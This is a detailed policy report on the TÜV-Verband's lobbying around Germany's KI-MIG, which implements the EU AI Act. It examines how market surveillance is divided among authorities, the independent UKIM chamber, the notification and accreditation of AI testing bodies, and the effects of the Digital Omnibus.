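# TÜV-Verband on Germany's National Implementation of the EU AI Act

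## The association, the AI Act's testing system and the German law

TÜV-Verband (the TÜV Association) represents the political interests of the TÜV companies, the German testing firms that inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant. These companies also want to test artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which regulates AI in the style of product-safety law, opens a market for them. The Act divides AI systems by risk. For some high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must have an independent body examine the system before it goes on sale.

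A testing company needs its home state's approval to do this work, and the state first needs an authority with the legal power to give that approval. Germany assigned the responsibilities in the KI-MIG, its AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, in force since 29 July 2026. By then, the association had been lobbying on the national implementation of the AI Act for two years.

### What the members sell

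Lobbyists in Germany must enter their budgets, staff and aims in a public register kept by the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The association's entry of 11 February 2026, in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), reports lobbying costs of between €1,100,001 and €1,110,000 for 2024 and lobbying staff equal to 5.92 full-time posts. These figures cover all of the association's lobbying. The entry lists 58 legislative projects, in fields from food safety to nuclear power, and gives no separate figure for AI, so the cost of the campaign described here is unknown.

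TÜV-Verband had 14 members at the end of 2023, all organisations, and their fees are its largest source of income. Its leaders also come from member companies. In June 2026 the members elected Dirk Stenkamp, the chief executive of TÜV NORD, as president, the association announced. Its statutes commit it to serving the common good in technology as well as its members' interests, and it says its tasks include helping to shape laws and technical standards.

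TÜV-Verband has a clear commercial interest in mandatory AI testing, since providers pay for independent tests and each category of system that needs one brings testers more customers. While the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the Act, TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) called for compulsory certification of all high-risk AI systems by notified bodies, the officially approved independent testers. The association argued that only an independent test can rule out conflicts of interest on the provider's side.

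This argument has some merit, because a company that grades its own product has a reason to grade it generously, and the EU has long required outside testers for many dangerous products. But a tester whom the provider chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, and the rule would have guaranteed demand for the services of the association's members. The EU legislators did not adopt it and left most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list to the providers' own checks. The remaining compulsory tests, and how quickly Germany approves testers for them, therefore matter more to the TÜV companies.

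The TÜV companies are also building a business in voluntary AI certification. According to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a release of 26 November 2026, their first joint certification programme goes into regular operation in 2027. They tested it with the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege. The release also reports that 73 percent of respondents in a TÜV survey consider voluntary AI certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest in this finding because its members are about to sell such certificates. A voluntary certificate may help a provider win customers, but it does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

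### Who checks a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system is sold, it undergoes a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

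*Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Europäisches Parlament und Rat, 2024), the German text of the Act as adopted, uses two lists to identify high-risk AI systems. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside check of the product. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

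In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, all except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system. The provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, checks that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and makes sure that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, and employers can start using the software without an outside review.

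Medical software takes the other route. A program that searches X-ray images for tumours is a medical device, and EU medical device law already requires its manufacturer to go to a notified body. That body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same examination, so the manufacturer does not need a separate procedure. However, the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI pointed out in *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (2025), a letter of 5 September 2025 to the federal digital ministry, that testers already approved for medical devices must also go through notification under the AI Act if they assess devices containing AI.

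This example may soon be out of date, because the EU is revising its medical device law. In December 2026 TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The association was again making a safety argument while also defending one of its members' established lines of business.

The provider of a biometric system, such as one for facial recognition, may assess the system alone if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical norms recognised by the Commission, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, or if the provider has departed from them, a notified body must assess the system. Testing companies therefore get work when standards are missing. They cannot assess systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, because a public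 market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

In its 2023 paper, the association said that notified bodies generally need comprehensive access to all necessary data, such as source code and training data. Under the Act as adopted, a notified body can get full access to the data sets used to train and test a system. It can get access to the trained model only on a reasoned request, after it has tried all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient. The Act also lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas of Annex III later, so the association's wider demand of 2023 could return.

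The German debate concerns three official functions related to these tests. A TÜV company that wants to examine the X-ray program can prove its competence and impartiality through accreditation, which in Germany comes from the DAkkS, the national accreditation body. Accreditation alone does not entitle the company to test under the AI Act. For that, it must apply to a notifying authority, the public body that approves testers, reports them to the European Commission and monitors them afterwards. Notification makes the company a notified body, whose certificates are valid throughout the EU. Since a provider may choose a notified body in any member state, a German tester still waiting for notification can lose customers to a competitor abroad.

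Market surveillance concerns products that are already on sale. A market surveillance authority can investigate both the X-ray program and the applicant-ranking software, order their providers to correct or withdraw them, and impose fines. An investigation may be the first time anyone outside the provider checks whether the applicant-ranking software meets the Act. Germany's main market surveillance authority under the Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail. Existing authorities are responsible for particular sectors.

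### From the first draft to the law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to name its authorities and set out their powers in national law. The German government's bill, which the Bundestag published, gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states' implementing laws. Germany's law, the KI-MIG, came into force almost a year after that.

Work on the law began under the previous government. A draft from its economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ), *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, was leaked. The draft had the short name KIMÜG, which the final law did not keep, and its full title referred to market surveillance and ensuring the conformity of AI systems. The title of the law as passed refers to "innovation promotion" instead of conformity. This is a fair sign that the political mood had changed, though the title does not determine how AI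 systems are tested.

The governing coalition broke up in November 2024. Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany* reports that the association's managing director, Joachim Bühler, argued that implementation should not wait for the next government and called on the opposition to cooperate. He said the law was needed so that Germany and Europe would not fall behind in the competition over AI. Implementation nevertheless waited for the new government, whose digital ministry finished its draft, BMDS (2025), on 11 September 2025, after the EU deadline had passed.

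The ministry then consulted states, associations and companies, and received 57 responses. One came from the DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of industry and commerce. It reported that businesses saw a chance for a respected seal of quality for AI from Germany or Europe, but also a risk of slow, bureaucratic and fragmented supervision. The testing companies and the businesses they would test thus both wanted clear and quick procedures, whatever their views on how many tests should be compulsory.

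The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026 and sent it on 13 February to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. On 23 March the Bundestag's digital committee held a public hearing. Kilian (2026), a board member of the German AI companies' association, submitted a written statement for the hearing, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, which began with the division of powers among the supervisory authorities. The Bundestag passed the bill in June.

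Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that some in the Bundesrat wanted to call in the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers, but the attempt failed and the Bundesrat approved the law. The association welcomed the outcome in its 10 July press release, *KI-MIG*, and called for working supervision and notification to be built up quickly. The law is dated 22 July 2026. It was published on 28 July as number 223 of that year's federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and took effect the next day. By then the EU had amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

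### The association's submissions

On 27 May 2026, the association had two entries in the lobby register on this subject. The older one, the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026), dates from 19 June 2024 and concerns the Act's interpretation and implementation at national and European level. The newer one, the Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026), dates from 10 October 2025 and concerns the ministry draft of September 2025.

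| Date | Register number | Sent to | Text in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | SG2406070009 | Bundestag committees and members, six federal ministries | PDF, 2 pages |
| 6 November 2024 | SG2412020004 | Bundestag members, seven federal ministries | PDF, 6 pages |
| 8 November 2024 | SG2412020013 | Bundestag members | PDF, 15 pages |
| 10 October 2025 | RV0020221 (the KI-MIG entry) | No recipients listed | None |

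All three papers with a public text date from 2024, before the present government took office. The association sent them to the previous coalition's ministries and members of parliament, but that coalition collapsed before passing the law, on 6 November 2024, the same day the six-page paper went out. The papers are therefore better evidence of what the association wanted from Germany in general than of what it thought of the paragraphs the digital ministry wrote a year later.

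Less public material is available on the association's views on the KI-MIG. Its register entry states an aim but had no position paper attached as of 27 May 2026. The association made a further submission in June 2026, too late for that version of the entry. It is also unclear whether the association was among the 57 who answered the ministry's consultation. The main sources for its views on the draft are therefore the short statement of aims in the register and its press releases.

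In its statement of aims, the association asks in general terms for an "efficient, effective" national implementation and supervisory structure, and for legal and planning certainty for independent testers, for example in the criteria and procedures for accreditation and notification. In the 2024 entry, it more specifically asks Germany to extend testers' existing sector approvals to AI instead of making them go through notification twice. This would save time and money for a medical device tester that already has an approval.

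On 23 March 2026, the day of the Bundestag hearing, TÜV Rheinland, one of the big TÜV companies, registered the same aims as the association, in the same words, in Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026). Both entries list the same two German laws as affected, the whistleblower protection act and the first book of the social code. The text still refers to "the present ministry draft", although the government's bill had replaced that draft weeks before. TÜV Rheinland evidently adopted the association's wording, so the two entries are better counted as one position than as two reached independently.

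## Naming the authorities: the Bundesnetzagentur and the sector regulators

The KI-MIG divides market surveillance among the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal states and the bodies that already supervise medical devices, toys and banks. The government calls this a hybrid approach. Germany could instead have given the task entirely to the Bundesnetzagentur, or left as much of it as possible to the existing regulators. The federal states and the data protection authorities also had claims to the task, but the KI-MIG names no data protection authority.

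### The case for each candidate

The Bundesrat wanted more central supervision. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, which appears with the government's replies in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), it warned that the bill would create duplicate structures at federal and state level. The Bundesrat argued that AI specialists are scarce and that parallel authorities might judge the same system differently. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well. The AI Act permits this, although by default the authority responsible for a product also supervises the AI in it.

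The government replied that nobody can assess the risk of an AI system separately from the machine, toy or medical device that contains it. It said one authority should therefore judge both, and companies should keep their existing official contact. This is a good argument for medical devices, where the harm from a software error depends on how doctors use the device. It does not apply to applicant-ranking software, which has no product regulator and for which the government also chose the Bundesnetzagentur.

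Manufacturers liked the mixed model. ZVEI's *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2025) welcomed the ministry draft in principle, especially its use of existing sector authorities, because companies already subject to harmonised product law would keep one central contact. BVDW (2026), the association of the digital economy, also expected existing expertise to prevent duplicate work. DIHK (2026), however, called the rules on the market surveillance structure partly opaque. The difference may reflect their members' situations, since a maker of medical devices gains from having one familiar regulator, while a company that builds AI into several products and also uses it to hire staff may have to deal with several.

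The states base their claim on Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which makes them responsible in principle for carrying out federal law. The government accepts that this also applies to EU law that takes direct effect, such as the AI Act. Hamburg therefore objected to the ministry's 2025 draft, which named the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority, arguing that market surveillance was a matter for the states. Hesse's state government, by contrast, fully agreed with the ministry's reasoning on the alternatives.

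Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, a data protection authority, or another body that meets the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in criminal matters, must supervise high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. The DSK, the joint conference of the federal and state data protection authorities, demanded these tasks for its members and wanted them to have the final say on data protection questions in AI supervision.

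### What TÜV-Verband said

In its Lobbyregister entry on the KI-MIG, TÜV-Verband links the "efficient, effective" structure it wants to the level of protection. Either a central authority or a mixed system could fit that description.

The association was a little more specific in a second Lobbyregister entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), which covers the EU's amendment of the AI Act. In that entry, the association asks for national testing and market surveillance structures to be built up quickly and opposes simplifications that would lower the protection of consumers, safety and fundamental rights. It sent an eleven-page paper on the amendment on 20 February 2026 and a two-page paper on 11 March, each to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four federal ministries.

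The TÜV-Verband does not name the Bundesnetzagentur or state a preference between central and sectoral supervision in either entry, and no fuller statement from it on this choice is known. It welcomed the finished law in July 2026, but that does not show that it approved of any particular clause.

Nobody from TÜV-Verband spoke at the March 2026 hearing either, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), which lists ten experts, including the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the federal cybersecurity office. Four years earlier, the association's managing director had answered the digital committee's questions on the draft AI Act (Bühler 2022, *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog*).

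Testing companies have a stake in how the state organises market surveillance, because an authority can object to a product that a notified body has certified if the two interpret the Act's requirements differently. Such disagreements become more likely with more authorities, unless someone coordinates the authorities' work.

### Who supervises what

Section 2 of the KI-MIG, in the text published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever the law does not name another authority. The main rules are these:

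| AI system | Market surveillance authority | Paragraph of section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems not assigned elsewhere, such as those for recruitment or education | Bundesnetzagentur | 1 |
| AI connected with products under Annex I, Section A, such as toys and medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product | 2 |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, or another competent financial supervisor | 3 and 4 |
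| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | 5 |
| AI that state or local public bodies supply or use | Authorities designated under state law | 6 |
| AI that federal finance authorities use to administer taxes | Bundesnetzagentur, which needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the rules | 7 |
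| AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Authorities designated under state law | 8 |

The arrangement for federal tax administration is unusual. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a violation and cannot reach agreement with the finance ministry by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case and can end up supervising its own administration.

The government also refused to have the Bundesnetzagentur enforce all of the Act's bans on AI practices. The Bundesrat had asked it to consider this because state product inspectors would need extra expertise to enforce the bans. The government wanted each company to deal with one authority per sector for high-risk rules, bans and transparency duties.

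An industrial robot might use AI to recognise a worker's hand and stop its arm. Under the product rule in the government's bill, the machinery authority would also have supervised this robot under the AI Act, because machinery then belonged to Section A of Annex I. The Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B, which covers products that the EU regulates mainly through their own sector laws. The robot therefore stays with the machinery authority, working under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the rules under that regulation.

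The applicant-ranking program is not part of a regulated product, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises its provider. The Bundesnetzagentur is still responsible if a bank uses the program to select staff. The government gave recruitment as an example of a use outside BaFin's remit and credit scoring as an example of one inside it, so a bank that uses AI for both has two AI supervisors.

If a town hall uses the same program, the authority designated by its state supervises that use. As section 2 is worded, the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the private company that sells the program. Two authorities may then examine the same software, which is the kind of overlap the Bundesrat feared.

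The Bundesrat also wanted BaFin to supervise AI with even an indirect connection to a bank's financial business. It pointed out that the AI Act's recitals mention risk management and corporate governance as reasons for involving financial regulators. The government answered that the Act requires a direct connection and that BaFin would otherwise have to build expertise far from its core work. It expected borderline cases to be resolved quickly. Credit scoring and recruitment are easy to classify, but software for a bank's internal risk management is not.

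### The independent chamber

The law creates the AI market surveillance chamber, known as UKIM, for the sensitive areas that the data protection authorities had claimed. Its members are the president and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, who decide by simple majority. They may not take instructions from anyone, and agency staff who work for the chamber answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. It cannot review whether the police were entitled to order a particular use of facial recognition.

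Several critics doubted that this arrangement is independent enough. The Bundesrat asked the government to reconsider the chamber, involve the data protection authorities and avoid EU infringement proceedings. In the committee report the Bundestag published in June, the Left party objected that the same people would lead both the agency and the chamber. The Greens wanted a separate independent office, modelled on Germany's office for supervising online platforms, but the committee rejected their motion.

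The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the directive's requirements, but it gave the Bundesrat no detailed reasons. The AI Act allows a body other than a data protection authority to carry out these tasks, so the DSK has no exclusive claim to them. The critics' objection to the chamber's leadership is harder to dismiss, because the chamber's members also run the agency, and a ban on instructions does not separate the two.

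### Federal coordination and state powers

The final law comes close to what Hamburg wanted for state and local public bodies. A new paragraph in the government's bill of February 2026 left the supervision of AI in these bodies to state authorities, and the government later cited serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal authority supervise them. The chamber for sensitive areas is therefore not responsible for facial recognition used by a state police force.

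The Bundesrat then complained that supervision would be split among many state authorities. It asked for at least twelve months to prepare, and for an option to transfer the task to a federal authority by treaty. These requests are compatible with Hamburg's objection, since a state can defend its powers and still prefer not to build a new authority to exercise them. The government refused the delay because the Bundesnetzagentur would have been in charge in the meantime, but it promised to examine the treaty option. Section 2 as passed does not include that option. However, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on 29 July that the states may delegate their powers over AI systems to it.

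The law relies on KoKIVO, the coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, to coordinate the authorities and work towards common answers to legal questions that arise in several sectors. State authorities that lack AI specialists can ask it for help with complex decisions. So can the notifying authorities and the DAkkS, the bodies that matter most to testing companies.

The internet industry association eco complained that KoKIVO cannot issue instructions. When the Bundesrat raised a similar concern, the government replied that the constitution forbids such instructions. Under the ban on mixed administration, federal and state authorities must keep their responsibilities separate, so the Bundesnetzagentur can advise a state authority but cannot decide for it. The Bundesrat had proposed that one authority's check should count for all the others, and asked for KoKIVO to study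 how to make this binding. The government declined, and had not yet determined whether the states could agree on such an arrangement among themselves. Even a well-staffed KoKIVO may therefore fail to stop two states from reaching different conclusions about the same AI system.

The division of responsibilities matters less to the public at the start of a case, because anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes the complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one it is.

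### Parliament's changes in June 2026

The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, kept the division of responsibilities largely intact and strengthened coordination. Under the government's bill, KoKIVO would have given expert support on request. After the committee's changes, it can also offer training and publish non-binding recommendations for inspections on its own initiative. The changes also let it advise the machinery authorities after the Omnibus.

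Parliament added a federal-state committee on AI, where the market surveillance authorities can compare how they handle actual cases. The parliamentary committee's report presents the new body as certain, but under the statute KoKIVO only "may" establish it. Its discussions are also non-binding, so it only partly addresses the problem eco raised.

Under other, more practical changes, the Bundesnetzagentur must publish on its website which authority does what and how to reach it, which partly addresses DIHK's complaint about opacity. It also keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. Insurance brokers and some other financial intermediaries now clearly fall under the Bundesnetzagentur instead of a financial supervisor.

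The government had planned to evaluate the whole structure after three years. The committee added an earlier review, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by the end of January 2028. The earlier review will cover how the authorities perform their tasks and work together. The later one must also consider the views of affected companies and the authorities' own assessments of their money, technology and staff.

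## Accrediting and notifying the testing bodies

Germany has several notifying authorities for AI testers. Under Section 3 of the KI-MIG, the authority that already approves testers for a regulated product also approves them for the AI in that product. The rules on market surveillance follow the same idea. Section 3 does not fully meet TÜV-Verband's demand that testers with a sector approval should not need a second notification.

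### From application to listing

A tester first has to find the right authority. For medical devices, this is the ZLG, the federal states' central office for supervising medicines and medical devices. BVMed's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025), the medical technology association's comment on the ministry draft, explains that a treaty between the states makes the ZLG responsible for designating and monitoring testers in this field. For radio equipment, the notifying authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, according to the agency's *Notification* page.

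Biometric systems such as facial recognition have no product regulator of this kind. The law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt assigns their testers to the market surveillance authority that Germany must name under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Until Germany names that authority, the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) takes on its role. A company that wants to test both X-ray software and facial recognition therefore needs two notifying authorities.

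German industry had expected a simpler arrangement. The industry federation BDI's comment on the government bill, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur as the general notifying authority, with allowance for existing sector structures. Section 3 as passed does not give the agency that general role.

Under Article 29 of the AI Act, the tester applies in the country where it is based. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to test. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise must supply other evidence that it meets Article 31's requirements. It also includes documents on any approvals it holds under other EU product laws.

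The requirements for testing bodies cover independence, organisation and competence. A testing body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design or market the systems it assesses, or sell advice that could compromise its judgement. It also needs permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data behind them and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

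Who assesses the testing bodies depends on the product. For medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I, the KI-MIG leaves this to whoever already assesses testers under the product law. For biometrics, the DAkkS assesses testers based in Germany and monitors them afterwards. The ministry draft had assigned the DAkkS every product sector that requires accreditation. BVMed objected that the ZLG does part of this work for medical devices, and asked for unambiguous wording. The final text does not name the ZLG but is consistent with its existing role.

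If the tester passes, the notifying authority authorises it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authority can attach conditions to the authorisation, set a time limit or reserve the right to revoke it. The authorisation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

Article 30 gives the Commission and the other member states two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If someone objects, the Commission consults the notifying member state and the tester, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If no one objects, the tester can begin work. The Commission gives it an identification number and lists it in NANDO, the public EU database of notified bodies. Accreditation shortens this stage by about six weeks, much less than the accreditation itself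 can take.

### What a medical device tester can carry over

The demand for a single notification predates the KI-MIG. TÜV-Verband (2024) included it in its original register entry, and the Lobbyregister still had the same wording in May 2026. It could mean that a tester would resubmit its old documents for a shorter check, or that it would automatically be allowed to test AI, with no new decision. It is unclear from the register entry which the association wants.

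The AI Act is not clear enough about whether a body already notified under a product law, such as the Medical Device Regulation, must go through a separate procedure before it can check the AI requirements. Article 43(3) lets the body check them if its independence, integrity and AI competence, as defined in Article 31, were assessed during notification under the product law. This suggests an extension of the existing approval. But Article 29(4) lets the body use documents from that approval to support its "designation procedure under this Regulation", which suggests that a separate procedure still takes place. The medical device industry assumed that a separate procedure was needed.

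If a company already assesses X-ray software as a medical device, the ZLG has documents on the company's ownership, its procedures for avoiding conflicts of interest and its record with manufacturers. Little of this changes because the software contains AI, so the company can reasonably reuse the documents.

The technical competence of a testing body already approved for medical software needs to be assessed again. Someone who has assessed medical software for years can judge whether the manufacturer tested it properly and whether a fault could harm patients. The AI Act adds questions about the training data, such as whether the images came from a range of patients and scanners similar to those in the hospitals that will use the program. A good testing body may already have staff who can judge this, but its existing approval does not prove that it does.

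The medical device industry thought that a testing body's existing approval came close to proving that it could test AI. BVMed counted 51 notified bodies under the Medical Device Regulation across Europe in October 2025. Almost all of them were approved for two of the regulation's codes, one for software and one for devices that contain software. BVMed wanted authorities to use Article 29(4) of the AI Act to designate experienced bodies quickly for AI in medical devices. It argued that a full procedure made sense only in sectors that had no outside testing before.

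ZVEI had made a similar proposal to the digital ministry a month earlier, on behalf of several medical device associations. It asked Germany to press the Commission and the other member states for a simplified procedure that would list testers in NANDO under their existing software codes, and it opposed new codes for medical AI. It most wanted a longer transition period, because testers had needed far more time than expected to renew their approvals when the current medical device rules came in.

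The case for a shorter procedure is good, but the codes are weak evidence of AI competence. BVMed itself wrote that only part of the software assessed under them can count as AI. A tester could hold the software code after years of assessing dosage calculators and never have examined a trained model. If NANDO shows only the old code, a manufacturer cannot tell this tester from one with AI experience. A simplified procedure that requires a few sample assessments and the qualifications of the responsible staff would solve most of this problem without repeating the whole approval.

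The idea also had support outside the TÜV companies, which have a commercial interest in quick approval. BDI, whose members would mostly be the testers' customers, wanted authorities to recognise existing accreditations and notifications and add the AI requirements to them. In Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), notified bodies for medical devices also wrote to the European Commission about their particular challenges under the AI Act.

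The KI-MIG partly meets the demand. A medical device tester deals with the authority it already knows, where the same staff can use the same files. But section 3 contains no shortened procedure for testers with an existing approval. The authority must still find that the applicant meets Article 31 before authorising and notifying it. Germany could not have waived this requirement, which comes from the EU regulation, but it could have told its authorities more precisely how to treat existing evidence.

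### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The recitals of the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, list the late development of national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason why complying with the Act had cost more than expected. TÜV-Verband had asked for workable designation and notification procedures during the negotiations, according to its Lobbyregister entry on the Omnibus.

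For a body that tests industrial robots, the most important change is the move of machinery to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's notification procedure no longer applies to this work, and the body relies on its approval under the Machinery Regulation instead. Machinery law may still require it to prove that it understands AI.

Medical devices stayed in Section A in this amendment, so the X-ray tester still falls under the AI Act. It could have fewer checks to do, however, because the Commission can now limit individual AI Act requirements where a Section A product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well. That would reduce duplicate testing, but testers would still need separate approval.

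The Commission's proposal of November 2025 provided for a single application and a single assessment for bodies seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows this. This is close to what TÜV-Verband demands, and it suits Germany's system, in which one authority would receive both requests. The proposal would also have made the assessment of the provider's quality management system part of the product procedure. KAN (2026), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, welcomed this change because it wanted the Act to keep strict protection for workers. The wording adopted in July 2026 may differ from the proposal.

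### The June 2026 paper on accreditation

TÜV-Verband makes its most detailed proposal about approving testers in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026). The paper concerns the EU's planned revision of the New Legislative Framework, the common rules behind most European product laws, rather than the KI-MIG. The AI Act is one of its examples, along with batteries, sustainability claims and cybersecurity.

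The association argues that when a new product law requires outside tests, testers must be ready by the date it begins to apply, and many of them first need accreditation. An accreditation body that has not finished its criteria or has too few assessors can therefore keep a competent tester out of the market while testers in better-prepared countries take the customers. The association expects small manufacturers to suffer most, since large corporate groups can turn to a foreign subsidiary or an existing network of testers.

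TÜV-Verband also argues that member states must have the necessary accreditation and notification structures in place on time because EU law must be fully effective in practice. It cites the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, in which the European Court of Justice held that a state can owe compensation to people harmed by its failure to carry out an EU directive. The judgment supports the general principle of effectiveness, but it does not show that states must have every accreditation service running on the first day.

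The proposal has two parts. First, each national accreditation body would have to keep an online list, in a common European format, of the services it can currently provide. It would have to break the list down by EU law, assessment procedure and technical standard, so a general statement that it accredits AI testers would not be enough.

The association considers an accreditation service "available" only if the accreditation body accepts complete applications, processes them on time, and already has assessment criteria, enough qualified assessors and a working decision procedure. The body would also publish average durations and give each applicant a realistic schedule. Announcing plans to build up a service would not count.

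Second, if the accreditation body at home does not offer a service, the tester could apply directly to one in another member state that does and complete the procedure there. It would not need the home body's consent or a certificate confirming that the service is unavailable. For example, a German company that wanted to test facial recognition could apply in the Netherlands if the Dutch body were ready before the DAkkS.

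The existing law, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, already contains parts of this system:

| Article | Present rule | What TÜV-Verband wants |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | A member state that finds it uneconomic to provide an accreditation service uses another state's accreditation body as far as possible | The tester can make the move itself |
| 7(1) | A tester applies at home, but may go abroad if its national body does not accredit the activity concerned | The tester may also go abroad if the service exists on paper but is not currently available |
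| 7(2) | The foreign body informs the tester's national body, which may take part as an observer | The national body needs no role, not even as an observer |
| 8(5) | An accreditation body identifies the activities it is competent to accredit | It also shows what it can complete within a reliable time |
| 12 | Accreditation bodies inform each other and the public about the activities they accredit | They publish current availability in a uniform digital format |

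The association has found a gap in Article 7. If the DAkkS had announced a programme for AI testers but was not yet accepting applications, it would be hard to say whether the DAkkS "does not perform" this accreditation. The regulation sets no date after which the tester may treat the service as missing, and the tester could be left waiting for an answer that its national body has little reason to give.

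The new rule would leave a similar gap, though. The association wants the information to be verifiable but doesn't say who would settle the dispute if the DAkkS listed a service as available and a tester considered its schedule unrealistic.

### Whether the standards would stay the same

TÜV-Verband says its proposal would not lower the standard of accreditation. No tester would receive accreditation merely because a deadline had passed, and the foreign body would carry out the full technical assessment. This argument assumes that accreditation bodies in different countries are equally strict.

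TÜV-Verband had argued the opposite eight months earlier. In *Standortfaktor Akkreditierung* (2025), it complained that the DAkkS adds national requirements to the international standards and so puts German testers at a disadvantage. It quoted the DAkkS as saying that it may always demand more than the European and international accreditation organisations do, and that testers have no right to the same treatment as in other member states. The DAkkS was commenting on an earlier draft rule, not the 2026 proposal, but its statement shows that it sees stricter national rules as legitimate.

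If the DAkkS is stricter, a German tester that seeks accreditation abroad may face an easier examination. The association gives three examples of the DAkkS's extra requirements. Two concern paperwork, and losing them might do little harm: certification bodies must formally approve audit plans and keep more evidence for longer. The third requires auditors to know at least as much as is usual in their client's line of business, whereas the international standard sets only general competence requirements. That rule could make a real difference for AI, where a tester has to question a provider's engineers about training data and model errors.

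The association calls such additions "gold-plating." It also reports, citing BAM, the federal institute for materials research and testing, that the DAkkS rejected 75 percent of the technical comments from the accreditation advisory board and accepted all the editorial ones. The board advises both the DAkkS and the government. The rejection rate suggests a poor working relationship, but it doesn't show whether the rejected comments would have improved the rules or loosened them.

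Two safeguards help prevent testing bodies from seeking out the weakest accreditor. Accreditation bodies undergo peer evaluation through their European association, European co-operation for Accreditation, which is why their certificates are accepted across the EU. A testing body accredited abroad would also still need a notification from the authority in its own country. But peer evaluation checks only whether an accreditation body meets the common requirements, not any additional rules set by the DAkkS. The German authority would have limited ability to insist on those rules, since national authorities must in principle accept certificates from accreditation bodies that have passed the evaluation.

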